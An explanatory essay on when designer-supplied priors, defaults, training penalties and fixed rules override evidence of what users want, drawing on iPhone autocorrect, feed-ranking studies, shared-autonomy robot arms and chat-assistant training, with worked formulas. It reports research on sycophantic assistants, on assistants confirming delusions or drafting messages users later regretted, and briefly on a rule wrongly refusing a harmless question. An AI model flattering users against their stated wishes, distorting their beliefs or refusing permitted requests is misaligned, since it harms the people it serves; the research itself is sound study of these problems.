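# When designer-supplied priors override what users actually want

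## Priors, defaults and preferences: what counts as an override

Recommender systems, assistive robots and chat assistants adapt to their users, but their designers first give them assumptions about what people want, default settings, and goals to pursue. The system then gathers evidence about a particular user, which sometimes conflicts with what the designer supplied. An override occurs when what the designer supplied determines the outcome despite that evidence.

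Autocorrect on a phone keyboard is the everyday example. For years, when iPhone owners correctly typed a certain English swear word, the phone changed it to "ducking". Ken Kocienda, the Apple engineer who wrote the feature for the first iPhone, explains in *I Invented the iPhone's Autocorrect* (2018) that he worked from the words people type most, their relative frequency, and the slips fingers are most likely to make on a touchscreen. iPhone in Canada's *iPhone Autocorrect Creator Explains Why it Can 'Ducking' Suck at Times*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal interview with Kocienda, says the feature used two word lists. The phone came with a static dictionary, which had 70,000 words when the iPhone launched, and a dynamic dictionary added new words by the third time the owner typed them. Kocienda also compiled a list of profanities with the rule: "Never ever help anybody type these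 words." According to 9to5Mac's report on the same interview, the main dictionary contained no expletives, so the software treated a correctly spelled swear word as a mistake and looked for the nearest word on its list.

In June 2023, Apple announced a change to iPhone autocorrect that gave the owner's own typing more weight against the built-in list. Apple's *iOS 17 makes iPhone more personal and intuitive* (2023) describes a new language model for autocorrect that runs on the phone and predicts words, but it doesn't mention swearing. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, alluded to it on stage, saying that when someone wants to type "a ducking word", "the keyboard will learn it, too". Treisman (2023), in *'What the duck' no more*, explains that the software picks up a person's habits over time, and that these affect which words it corrects. Prakash (2023), in *A 'ducking' annoying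 iPhone autocorrect issue is finally getting fixed*, also quotes Federighi as saying that predictions improve with the words a person uses.

*Apple's predictive text restrictions include political terms* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the independent researcher Derik Kauffman found tens of thousands of words and phrases that the iPhone keyboard will not suggest or, in most cases, let people enter by swiping. Most are vulgar or offensive, or concern drugs, sex or violence, but some are political, such as "United Ireland". Citing Kauffman's site, *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing* (anoni.net community, 2026) adds that the keyboard suggests a single word labelled vulgar only after the user has typed it three times, and never suggests one labelled offensive, however often the user types it.

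### The terms

A *built-in element* is anything the designer supplies that shapes the system's behaviour. One kind is the *prior*, which is what a system assumes about a user before it has evidence about them. Strictly, a prior assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, and evidence then shifts those probabilities. Kocienda's word frequencies served as a prior. A *default* is the setting or behaviour that applies unless someone changes it. A *task objective* is the quantity designers build a system to increase or reduce. A *fixed rule* holds whatever the user does or asks, as with the words Apple labels offensive. A *learned preference*, by contrast, is the system's estimate of what a user wants, drawn from behaviour, corrections or requests.

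| | Video feed | Robot arm | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | A new viewer probably likes what is popular nearby | A person at a laid table probably wants the cup | A person asking about a medicine is probably an adult patient |
| Default | The next video starts by itself | The arm moves at medium speed | Replies are friendly and of medium length |
| Task objective | Watch time | Time to finish the task | Predicted rating of the reply |
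| Fixed rule | No videos from a banned category | The arm stops above a set contact force | No help with building a bomb |
| Learned preference | This viewer likes chess | This person is reaching for the spoon | This person wants short answers |

Something is a default if the user can change it and a fixed rule if they can't, so two nearly identical lists can be classified differently. Tom's Hardware's *Android Has 1,400 Words It Doesn't Want You to Type* describes a list in an older version of Google's phone software that kept the keyboard from completing words such as "geek", "butt" and even the company name "Garmin". Owners could turn the list off in the keyboard settings, so it was a default. According to anoni.net, Apple's support page showed no such switch for its phrase list as of 15 November 2026, so that list is a fixed rule.

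OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document about how the company's models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's commentary on it, separates hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can change, from defaults, which they can. It calls a default the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. A hint from the user can change some defaults, such as tone, but only an explicit instruction can change others, such as truthfulness and objectivity.

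A "best guess" default applies the designer's prior about what users want. Many defaults are chosen for other reasons. For example, a company may turn on autoplay because it lengthens viewing, without believing that viewers want it.

### How each kind of system takes in evidence

A recommender system chooses a few items for one person from a very large catalogue. It uses explicit signals, which are deliberate feedback such as pressing "Not interested", and implicit signals, which are behaviour treated as feedback, such as watching to the end or scrolling past. Implicit signals are far more plentiful because everyone who uses a feed produces them constantly, while few people press the buttons. In a common design, a model predicts how likely the person is to watch, like or share each candidate item, based on their own history and the histories of similar people. The system multiplies each prediction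 by a weight, adds up the results for each item and sorts the items by their totals. The predictions reflect the learned preference, while the designers express the task objective through the weights they choose.

A robot arm has less evidence of what its user wants, and that evidence arrives faster. Many people who need an arm steer it with a joystick or similar device that gives two or three directions at a time, while the arm can move and turn in six or more. Designers compensate with shared autonomy, which combines the person's commands with the robot's own. In a typical version, the robot holds a goal set, the list of goals the user might have. It compares each push of the joystick with the path each goal would require and raises the probability of the goals that fit. The robot then mixes its own movement towards the likeliest goal with the person's command. Its share of the mixture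 is the blending weight, α, which runs from 0 for the user alone to 1 for the robot alone. All of this can happen within a few seconds, using input from a person whose hand may be shaking.

A chat assistant draws on evidence gathered in training and in use. During training, developers collect judgements from many people about which replies are better, and adjust the model towards those replies. For any single user, those judgements come from other people, so they work much like a prior. In use, the assistant has the request itself, the earlier conversation, and sometimes standing instructions or notes from past conversations. People can state what they want, which a joystick hardly allows. But under what OpenAI calls the chain of command, each instruction from the company, a developer or a user has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails in a conflict. OpenAI also notes that an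 assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or purpose.

### A three-part test

An outcome counts as an override when all three of these conditions hold:

1. Evidence of the user's preference was available to the system.
2. The outcome went against that evidence.
3. A change to the built-in element, with the same evidence, would have changed the outcome.

The correction to "ducking" meets all three conditions. The owner typed the right letters, often after typing the same word many times before, the phone replaced it with a different word, and with different lists the same taps would have left the swear word alone. Adding the word to the main dictionary might have achieved little while the rule about profanities stayed in force, as might dropping the rule while the dictionary lacked the word. When either of two built-in elements is enough to block an outcome, the third condition applies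 to the pair.

That condition also needs limits, because a sufficiently different product would always have behaved differently. The change must be to an identifiable element, and the alternative must be one a designer could realistically have chosen. Outsiders can seldom make such a change themselves, but they can sometimes find close comparisons. The Jerusalem Post recounts that when Reuters tried some of Kauffman's phrases, swiping "white man" produced "white mean", while "red man" and "blue man" came out correctly. The gestures are of the same kind, which suggests that the list caused the error.

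The same tests show where the first condition matters. Reuters could swipe "dictator Trump", but the keyboard would not suggest the name after "dictator". One typed word is weak evidence of what the user wants next, so a missing suggestion is at most a marginal override, while replacing a word the user has swiped is a clear one. In a demonstration that anoni.net describes, swiping "conspiracy" after "left wing" even changed "wing", which was already on the screen, to "wrong".

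Overrides also differ in how hard they are to undo. Apple told Reuters that people can always type any word they like and reject any suggestion. A *user correction*, an act by which a user works against or changes the system's behaviour, then takes a few extra taps. Other corrections take some ingenuity. 9to5Mac reports that Joanna Stern, the Journal's reporter, entered her favourite profanities as contacts in her address book so that autocorrect wouldn't change them.

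### What the test rules out

Many unwelcome results come from too little data. Kocienda's essay describes someone who types "havom" when they mean "bacon". If that person did mean "havom", perhaps as the name of a new puppy, the correction is a nuisance, but a single unknown string could easily be a typo, so the first condition is barely met. It is met once the person has typed the word three or four times. Chat assistants face the same problem with vague requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The request has more than one possible meaning, and choosing the wrong one is a misunderstanding unless something else the user said had already ruled it out.

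A technical fault can look exactly like an override to the user. In March 2026 AppleInsider reported on a bug in iOS 26 that dropped letters when people typed quickly. The phone showed the tap but failed to insert the character, so autocorrect worked from damaged text and suggested wrong words. Because the letter was lost before autocorrect used any word list, a different list would have produced a different wrong word, and the remedy was to repair the keyboard.

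Rules that protect third parties are harder to separate from overrides, because read literally they meet the test for one. Someone asks plainly for help with a bomb, the assistant declines, and without the rule it might have complied. But the first condition covers only preferences about matters that are the user's own to settle, such as the wording of a message, the route of a spoon or the length of an answer, and the safety of strangers is not among them. Fortune (2026) reports that the document guiding Anthropic's assistant Claude includes one such rule, never to provide meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks. Anthropic argues that bright lines of this sort make a model more predictable and easier to test, and concedes that people can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. A refusal is still an override if the rule protects no one, as when a rule against weapons blocks a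 student's harmless question about yeast.

Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, usually fails the second condition because the outcome matches what the user seems to want. The complaint is that sycophancy follows those apparent wants too readily, at the expense of the user's *considered preference*, meaning what they would endorse on reflection and with relevant information. The exception is flattery that goes against explicit evidence of what the user wants. If a writer asks for harsh criticism of a draft and gets praise because training has rewarded praise in general, that praise is an override.

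### Why a system needs some prior

A system has to show new users something before it has any evidence of what they like. Even picking videos at random relies on a prior, and a poor one, that a newcomer is equally likely to enjoy any of them. A designer who wants the system to learn everything from the user must still decide how quickly it learns. Apple chose a threshold of three typings, and 9to5Mac notes that a person who makes the same typing error three times teaches it to the phone.

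Good priors also help in ways users rarely notice. When Stern turned autocorrect off for a day, she wrote that she "barely lived to tell the tale", and iPhone in Canada remarks that users see autocorrect's errors but never its many successful corrections. Complaints therefore understate how well a prior performs. Defaults also save effort. OpenAI defends its own partly by arguing that people can anticipate what an assistant will do without writing full instructions each time. Problems start when a prior or default does not give way to accumulated evidence about a particular person.

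### Intention and beneficiary

A designer who deliberately includes a prior or a rule may not mean it to prevail over a given user. An override is *intended* if the designer foresaw this kind of conflict and wanted the prior or rule to win. Kocienda's rule against helping people type profanities was intended. Replacing a fully typed profanity with "ducking" looks more like a by-product, since the keyboard could withhold help without changing the word. Kauffman's findings include a more clearly accidental override. The phone stores a short numerical fingerprint of each blocked phrase instead of its text, and anoni.net reports that 176 meaningless English strings happen to match a stored fingerprint, so the keyboard blocks them too. Chat assistants are prone to unintended overrides because training sets behaviour indirectly. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach a model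 things that contradict the company's published document, and says it treats these as serious bugs.

Whether something is an override is a separate question from whom it serves. A speed limit on a robot arm may frustrate its user while protecting that user from injury, and intended overrides like this raise the question of paternalism. To hold attention, a feed may keep offering videos a viewer has rejected, which serves the company. In its commentary, OpenAI commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but it also lists maintaining its "license to operate" among the company's goals, so it gives some weight to its own position too.

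One rule often serves both the user and the designer. Kauffman found it understandable that Apple would want to save people from sending an obscenity by accident. An editor at Macworld, quoted by anoni.net, thought Apple more likely wanted to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Apple did not tell Reuters why it had flagged particular political terms. The design gives a partial clue to its motives, because a rule against accidents can relax once somebody has typed a word three times. The rule for vulgar words does this, but the rule for offensive words never relaxes. Preventing accidents explains the stricter rule only if Apple considers a single unintended slur worse than any amount of inconvenience to people who meant what they typed.

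## What a user wants: clicks, requests and considered judgement

When someone types a swear word letter by letter, there is little doubt about what they want, but the designers of a video feed have less clear evidence of what its users want. Suppose Martin presses "Not interested" on a video of football betting tips and, in the box that opens, asks for fewer like it. Over the next week the feed offers him a dozen more, and he watches nine of them to the end. Whether the feed went against his preference depends on what counts as evidence of that preference, and there are four main candidates.

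### Four measures of wanting

*Behaviour* is what someone does with the things a system presents, such as what they click, how long they watch and whether they come back. Economists call this *revealed preference*, on the theory that people show what they want by choosing it. By this measure Martin wants betting videos, whatever he typed in the box. Behaviour is harder to fake than an answer to a question, but much of it happens too fast to involve any judgement. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views over-represent quick emotional reactions, so a system trained on them learns what people react to more than what they would choose after some thought.

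An *explicit request* is what the person tells the system to do, through a button, a setting or a sentence. Martin asked for fewer betting videos, not none, so one or two a week might have honoured the request. (Researchers have audited how far such buttons change a feed.) Requests can also misrepresent what a person wants. Martin may have made his on an evening when he lost £50, and no longer mean it, or he may have asked for what he thinks a sensible person would ask for.

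*Approval at the time* is the rating someone gives during an experience or just after it, such as a thumbs-up or an answer to "Did you enjoy this?" This rating can differ from what the person does. Martin might rate all nine videos highly because the presenters are funny, or he might rate each one poorly and still watch the next.

A person's *considered preference*, their view on reflection, is the best candidate for what they really want, and the hardest to observe. If Martin went through his bank statements and found out who pays the tipsters, he might want no betting videos at all. Or he might conclude that he never bets more than he can afford, that the videos are harmless fun, and that he made his request in a bad mood. Logs don't record which he would conclude, so a designer has to infer it from the other three measures or ask him at a moment when he is likely to think about it.

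What people engage with can differ from what they say they want, even within a minute. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a survey in which young adults had one minute with a mock feed of eight posts. They also divided a fixed number of coins among types of content to show how much of each they wanted to see. The researchers recorded a gap whenever someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none.

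### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, concluding that the guest loves chips. But the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Like the well-meaning host, the company in their model tries to make its users as happy as possible, but it can see only how long they stay.

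The model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. Four quantities describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever the person could be doing instead, per item.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants to go on.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves to the next item before the reflective self has any say. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

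A session has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the person gains *v* − *W* per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Afterwards the person gets nothing from the items and loses *W* on each, but can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. So, for anyone who visits at all:

Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

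Welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self foresees all this, and if the expected welfare is negative the person stays away.

In this example, *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, and the company makes its content steadily more moreish while changing nothing else.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Average session, in items | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
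| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

At *p* = 0.8 the user watches four more items than at *p* = 0, and each extra item lowers their welfare by 1, so it falls from 5 to 1. A company that judged its content by session length would see every step down to the fourth row as an improvement, and then lose the user without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero welfare.

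Better content can produce the same average session of 14 items, but with a welfare of 7. This happens if *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises to about 0.93, so that the reflective self stays interested for longer. The company can't tell from session length alone which of the two it has built.

Gripping videos are often good ones, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose that *v* rises by 0.4 times *p* as the content becomes more moreish. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. Sessions keep getting longer until *p* is about 0.9, when they average nearly 19 items and welfare has fallen to zero.

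All of this is theory, and it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, though some philosophers doubt that there is a "true" preference behind people's mistakes. The authors also distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past consumption changes what the next dose does for a person. The theory supports a narrow conclusion about Martin, which is that a company would see nine videos watched to the end whether he loved them or couldn't stop. The company in the model never receives evidence like his request.

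### Twitter's ranking against its users' answers

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared users' behaviour with their stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets shuffled together and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

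Earlier internal experiments at Twitter showed that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed, so judged by their behaviour, users prefer it. When asked, however, participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher, a tiny difference, and among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The engagement ranking picked tweets whose authors sounded angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24). It left readers feeling worse about that side, but also slightly happier.

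The researchers then simulated a third feed by re-sorting each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's own answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan, largely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. A feed that follows stated preferences may therefore please its users more and show them less disagreement. The simulation had few tweets to draw on, and engagement ranking had already chosen half of them, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

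The survey question falls between two of the four measures. Like a request, it asks what people want to see in future, but they answer moments after reading a tweet, so their immediate reaction may colour the answer. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a measure closer to considered preference. They asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, and at −0.15 with those in what the algorithm amplified from the same accounts. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

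Epstein and colleagues found that some kinds of engagement reflect users' values better than others. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well. The posts they replied to matched far less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, apparently because people reply to things that annoy them. According to a document Twitter published in 2023, its ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that this creates a loop in which arguing with a post brings more posts of the same kind. They haven't tested that causally, and their data on individual engagement cover only 149 people. If they are right, a good part of the gap between users' values and their feeds comes from which behaviour a company counts, and the company can change that without asking users anything.

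### When people approve of what they later regret

The judgements used to train a chat assistant reflect what people approve of at the time, usually in single replies or short exchanges. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how well such judgements last. They adjusted a language model to be more or less "relationship-seeking" (warm, personal and keen to bond) and had 2,028 British adults talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But participants' sadness at parting from the model, a sign of attachment, grew over the month, and grew faster with the warmer versions. Participants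 never rated the warm versions as more helpful, and the month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. A developer who looked only at the first session would have overestimated how much people would keep liking the warmth.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious harm in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mostly measures *potential* for disempowerment, for example when an assistant confirms a delusion, judges someone's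 partner, or writes every message in a courtship. Language models graded the conversations, and in a validation test they came within one severity level of human graders more than 95% of the time.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. There were also signs of actual harm. In about 0.018% of conversations, people had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant drafted, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message don't always come back to say so.

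Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that the user had come to believe something false, but well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. These low ratings are partly a result of the method, since graders counted expressions of regret among the signs. Even so, the pattern suggests that ratings reflect what users know at the time, and users who have accepted a false belief don't know it is false.

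The ratings are limited evidence because they cover whole conversations, they come from the minority of users who rate, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. The authors also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an assistant, as others defer to a doctor. The training signal did not clearly reward disempowering replies. The authors used a preference model, which predicts the replies people would favour and helps to steer an assistant's training, to choose among up to 32 candidate replies to prompts written to invite disempowerment. Choosing by its scores did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

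Few of these conversations contain an override, as with most sycophancy, because people asked for a script or a verdict and got one. A system that measures only requests and ratings would count them as successes.

### Preferences that form in use

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that considered preference is the fixed target it has seemed so far. They point out that a preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons. In their account, people first evaluate options by several different values, then weigh those values against each other as far as they can, and then decide. Martin might care about excitement, about having something to discuss with friends who bet, about money, and about being honest with his wife. He weighs these differently with his friends on a Saturday than alone on a Tuesday night. A system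 that records only his choices doesn't capture the values behind them or how he weighed them, so it can't tell how he would choose in a situation it hasn't seen.

People sometimes weigh their options without reaching a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. Such a person may have no preference for a system to discover, however good its data.

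Preferences also change. If Martin changes his mind because he learns how much he has lost, a designer can reasonably aim at what he would want if he knew. But tastes also drift and adapt to what is on offer, and these changes don't make the later preference better informed than the earlier one. A feed that has shown Martin betting videos for a year may have helped create the taste it now serves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to judge a whole course of interaction partly by whether the person endorses it, given their preferences at some later time *T*. The choice of *T* matters a great deal, since Martin might endorse his year of videos during a winning streak in June and reject it in December. Used alone, the standard would also reward a system for persuading people to approve of what it had done to them.

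Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are useful data but the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, which should instead meet the standards society agrees on for assistants. In their sketch of these standards, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what someone wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and leaves people free to change their values without manipulating them. It also recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request. They accept that matching preferences works well enough for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one consideration against another.

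### What it takes to discount a request

Designers can abuse the idea that values can outrank requests by using it to explain away any request that is inconvenient. A request is evidence from the person who knows the circumstances and will live with the result, so anyone who sets it aside needs better evidence. The evidence designers have most of, such as viewing records, is often worse. Martin's single request for fewer betting videos is better evidence of what he wants than the nine he watched. He might have watched them because he wanted to or because he was trying to stop and failing, but hardly anyone who wants more betting videos asks for fewer.

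People also know things about their tastes that their records don't show. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. In the 551 cases where a member rated the film at least a day later, the members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with their eventual ratings, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.34 for the site's predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for three stronger recommenders that the researchers trained. Adding a member's forecast to all the information available to the recommenders cut the error by 26%.

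The advantage has limits. The trained recommenders ranked one person's films about as well as the person did, and on old films with many ratings they did as well or better. The study also measured outcomes by ratings after viewing, which show approval rather than considered preference, so it can't settle whether Martin is right about what is good for him. Members left 98.8% of the site's prompts unanswered. Because most people never say what they want, designers have to rely on behaviour most of the time, but that is no reason to prefer behaviour when someone has said what they want.

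A more ambitious alternative is to infer the need behind a request. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavior Latticing* that people often struggle to put their needs into words, and give the example of a student who has a chatbot do her homework although she wants to master the subject. Their software observes someone's computer use for several days and forms hypotheses about their motives. In a trial with 12 people, the actions it proposed met participants' underlying needs better than a comparison system's did, and were just as useful in the moment. In a separate test, raters found its inferences deeper than those of an existing method but somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72 on a scale from −3 to 3). These results reasonably support offering the student a study plan, but they are weak grounds for refusing to help with her homework.

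A designer who suspects that a request is out of date can also ask the user again. *Compass* (2026) describes a tool that prompts people to reflect while they browse, turns their answers into preferences they can edit, and periodically reminds them of those preferences. Users set how often it interrupts. A similar tool in Martin's feed could ask him on a quiet Monday whether he still wants fewer betting videos, and his request would stand until he said otherwise. If he had asked for more of them, a designer who thought gambling was harming him would need equally good evidence to override the request. That evidence would be harder to find, because his request and his viewing would agree.

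## How built-in assumptions outweigh evidence about a user

A system can have good evidence of what a user wants and still act against the user's wishes. Sometimes the designer's assumption is weighted so heavily that the evidence barely changes the system's estimate. In other cases the estimate is accurate, but a score, a training penalty or a rule determines the outcome anyway. In each case, a short calculation shows whether more evidence would ever change the result.

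### A strong prior

Suppose a music app has to guess whether a listener wants lively music (A) or calm music (B). Its designer assumes that users pick A 80% of the time, and makes this prior worth 100 observations. In effect the app starts as if it had already seen the listener pick A 80 times and B 20 times, and it adds real choices to that tally:

Estimated chance of A = (80 + *a*) / (100 + *n*)

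Here *n* is the number of choices the listener has made, and *a* is how many of them were A. This listener picks A only 10% of the time. After 20 choices, two of them A, the estimate is 82/120, or 68%, so an app that plays the more likely choice still plays lively music. The estimate falls to 50% only after 75 choices. With a prior that also starts at 80% but is worth only 10 observations, it falls to 50% much sooner.

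| Choices seen | Estimate, prior worth 100 | Estimate, prior worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 20 | 68% | 33% |
| 75 | 50% | 18% |
| 300 | 28% | 12% |
| 1,300 | 15% | 11% |

Twenty choices are strong evidence here. Someone who really picked A 80% of the time would have less than a one in ten billion chance of picking it so rarely. The estimate stays high because a prior worth 100 observations assumes that users are nearly all alike, with about 95% of them picking A between 72% and 87% of the time. If that is true of the app's users, using the prior gives better estimates for almost all of them than 20 choices alone would. But it gives a poor estimate for a listener whose tastes the designer thought practically impossible.

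The shape of a prior can matter more than its weight. Suppose the designer had assumed that 99% of listeners pick A 80% of the time, and that 1% are calm-music fans who pick it 10% of the time. A fan is 4.5 times as likely as anyone else to pick B (90% against 20%). After four Bs in a row, the probability that this listener is a fan rises from 1% to 81%, and the estimated chance of A drops to 24%, even though the designer needed to know only that such fans exist, not that this listener was one.

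Real evidence also tends to repeat itself. Ten calm songs in one evening may reflect a single mood, so a careful system counts them as fewer than ten separate choices. *Belief or Circuitry* (2026) uses a formula with this feature to describe how language models pick up a pattern from the examples in a prompt. The model starts with some scepticism *s*, measured as the logarithm of the odds against the pattern. Each example adds evidence of strength *g*, but with diminishing returns *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the examples overlap more. The model tips from doubt to acceptance when the number of examples reaches

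*N* = (*s* / *g*)^(1/(1 − *d*))

With *s* = 4 (odds of about 55 to 1 against) and *g* = 0.5, eight independent examples are enough. At *d* = 0.5, it takes 64.

### A missing possibility

Bayes' rule tells a system how to revise the probability of each option when evidence arrives:

New probability of an option = (old probability × chance of this evidence if the option is true) / (the sum of that product over all the options)

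If the old probability is zero, the top line is zero, and so is the new probability. The next update starts from that zero, so the option stays at zero forever.

Suppose a film service infers which language a household wants. Its designer listed only English, Spanish and French as options, leaving out Portuguese. The household then watches three films in Portuguese.

| Language wanted | Chance that such a household picks a Portuguese film | Portuguese left out: start → after three films | Portuguese at 0.1%: start → after three films |
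|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 70% → 3% | 69.9% → 0.3% |
| Spanish | 5% | 20% → 94% | 20% → 10% |
| French | 2% | 10% → 3% | 10% → 0.3% |
| Portuguese | 60% | 0% → 0% | 0.1% → 89% |

With Portuguese left out, the films lead the service to assign a 94% probability that the household wants Spanish, because Spanish is the least bad explanation on the list. More films would raise that probability further. If Portuguese had started with a probability of one in a thousand, three films would have been enough to reveal that the household wanted it. The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice never to assign a probability of exactly zero to anything that could logically be true. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

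Designers rarely assign a user's goal zero probability explicitly, but they can do so in effect by leaving it off the list of goals a robot considers. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the robot updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule, and the researchers cap each probability at 0.95 so that the robot doesn't become overconfident. The cap leaves some probability for the other goals on the list but none for a missing goal, so the robot also keeps proposing new goals as the task goes on.

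### A weighted sum

Martin, who asked his video feed for fewer betting videos and then watched nine of the next twelve to the end, has given the feed accurate information about both facts. Suppose the feed scores each video like this:

Score = 10 × (predicted chance that he watches to the end) − 2 (if he has pressed "Not interested" on the topic)

| | Predicted watching | Watching term | Dislike term | Score |
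|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting video | 0.75 | 7.5 | −2 | 5.5 |
| Chess video | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The betting video ranks higher. A disliked video stays ahead whenever its advantage in the watching term (here 3.5 points) is larger than the penalty for the dislike (2 points). The prediction about Martin is correct and his button press is on record, but the designer chose a penalty too small to change the ranking.

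More viewing data makes things worse for him. If he keeps finishing betting videos and the prediction rises to 0.9, the score rises to 7. Pressing the button again might help, depending on how the penalty is applied, which users can't see. If each press subtracts another 2 points, a second press lowers the original score to 3.5 and the chess video ranks higher. If the penalty applies only once, more presses don't change the order.

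Blending in a robot arm is a weighted sum too. Fu and colleagues write it in its usual form:

Movement = α × (robot's command) + (1 − α) × (user's command)

Suppose the user pushes left at 10 centimetres a second while the robot's command is to move right at the same speed. If α, the weight on the robot's command, is 0.7, the arm moves right at 4 centimetres a second (7 − 3). If α is 0.1, it moves left at 8 centimetres a second (9 − 1). With equal and opposite commands like these, the arm moves in the user's direction only if α is below 0.5. Fu and colleagues keep α at 0 until one goal's probability passes 0.8, then raise it only to 0.1, so that the user can always overrule the robot.

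### A penalty for leaving the reference model

To train a chat assistant on human raters' judgements, developers fit a *reward model* that scores replies, and then make high-scoring replies more likely. They commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the same assistant before this stage of training. Training then tries to maximise

Average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

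The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the new model's replies. The number β sets its weight. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why a developer would want the penalty. Without it, the model that maximizes reward gives only the single highest-scoring reply, and in practice models trained on reward alone become less fluent and more repetitive.

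Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the best possible model under this objective. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't raise the total. This means that reward − β × log(new probability / reference probability) must come out the same for every reply, and rearranging gives

New probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

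The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Korbak and his co-authors read the formula as a form of Bayes' rule, in which the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

Suppose the reference model answers a question in a long style 95% of the time and a short style 5% of the time, and the reward model scores the short style 1 point higher. The odds of a short reply after training are then (5/95) × e^(1/β).

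| β | Share of short replies after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 0.34 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |

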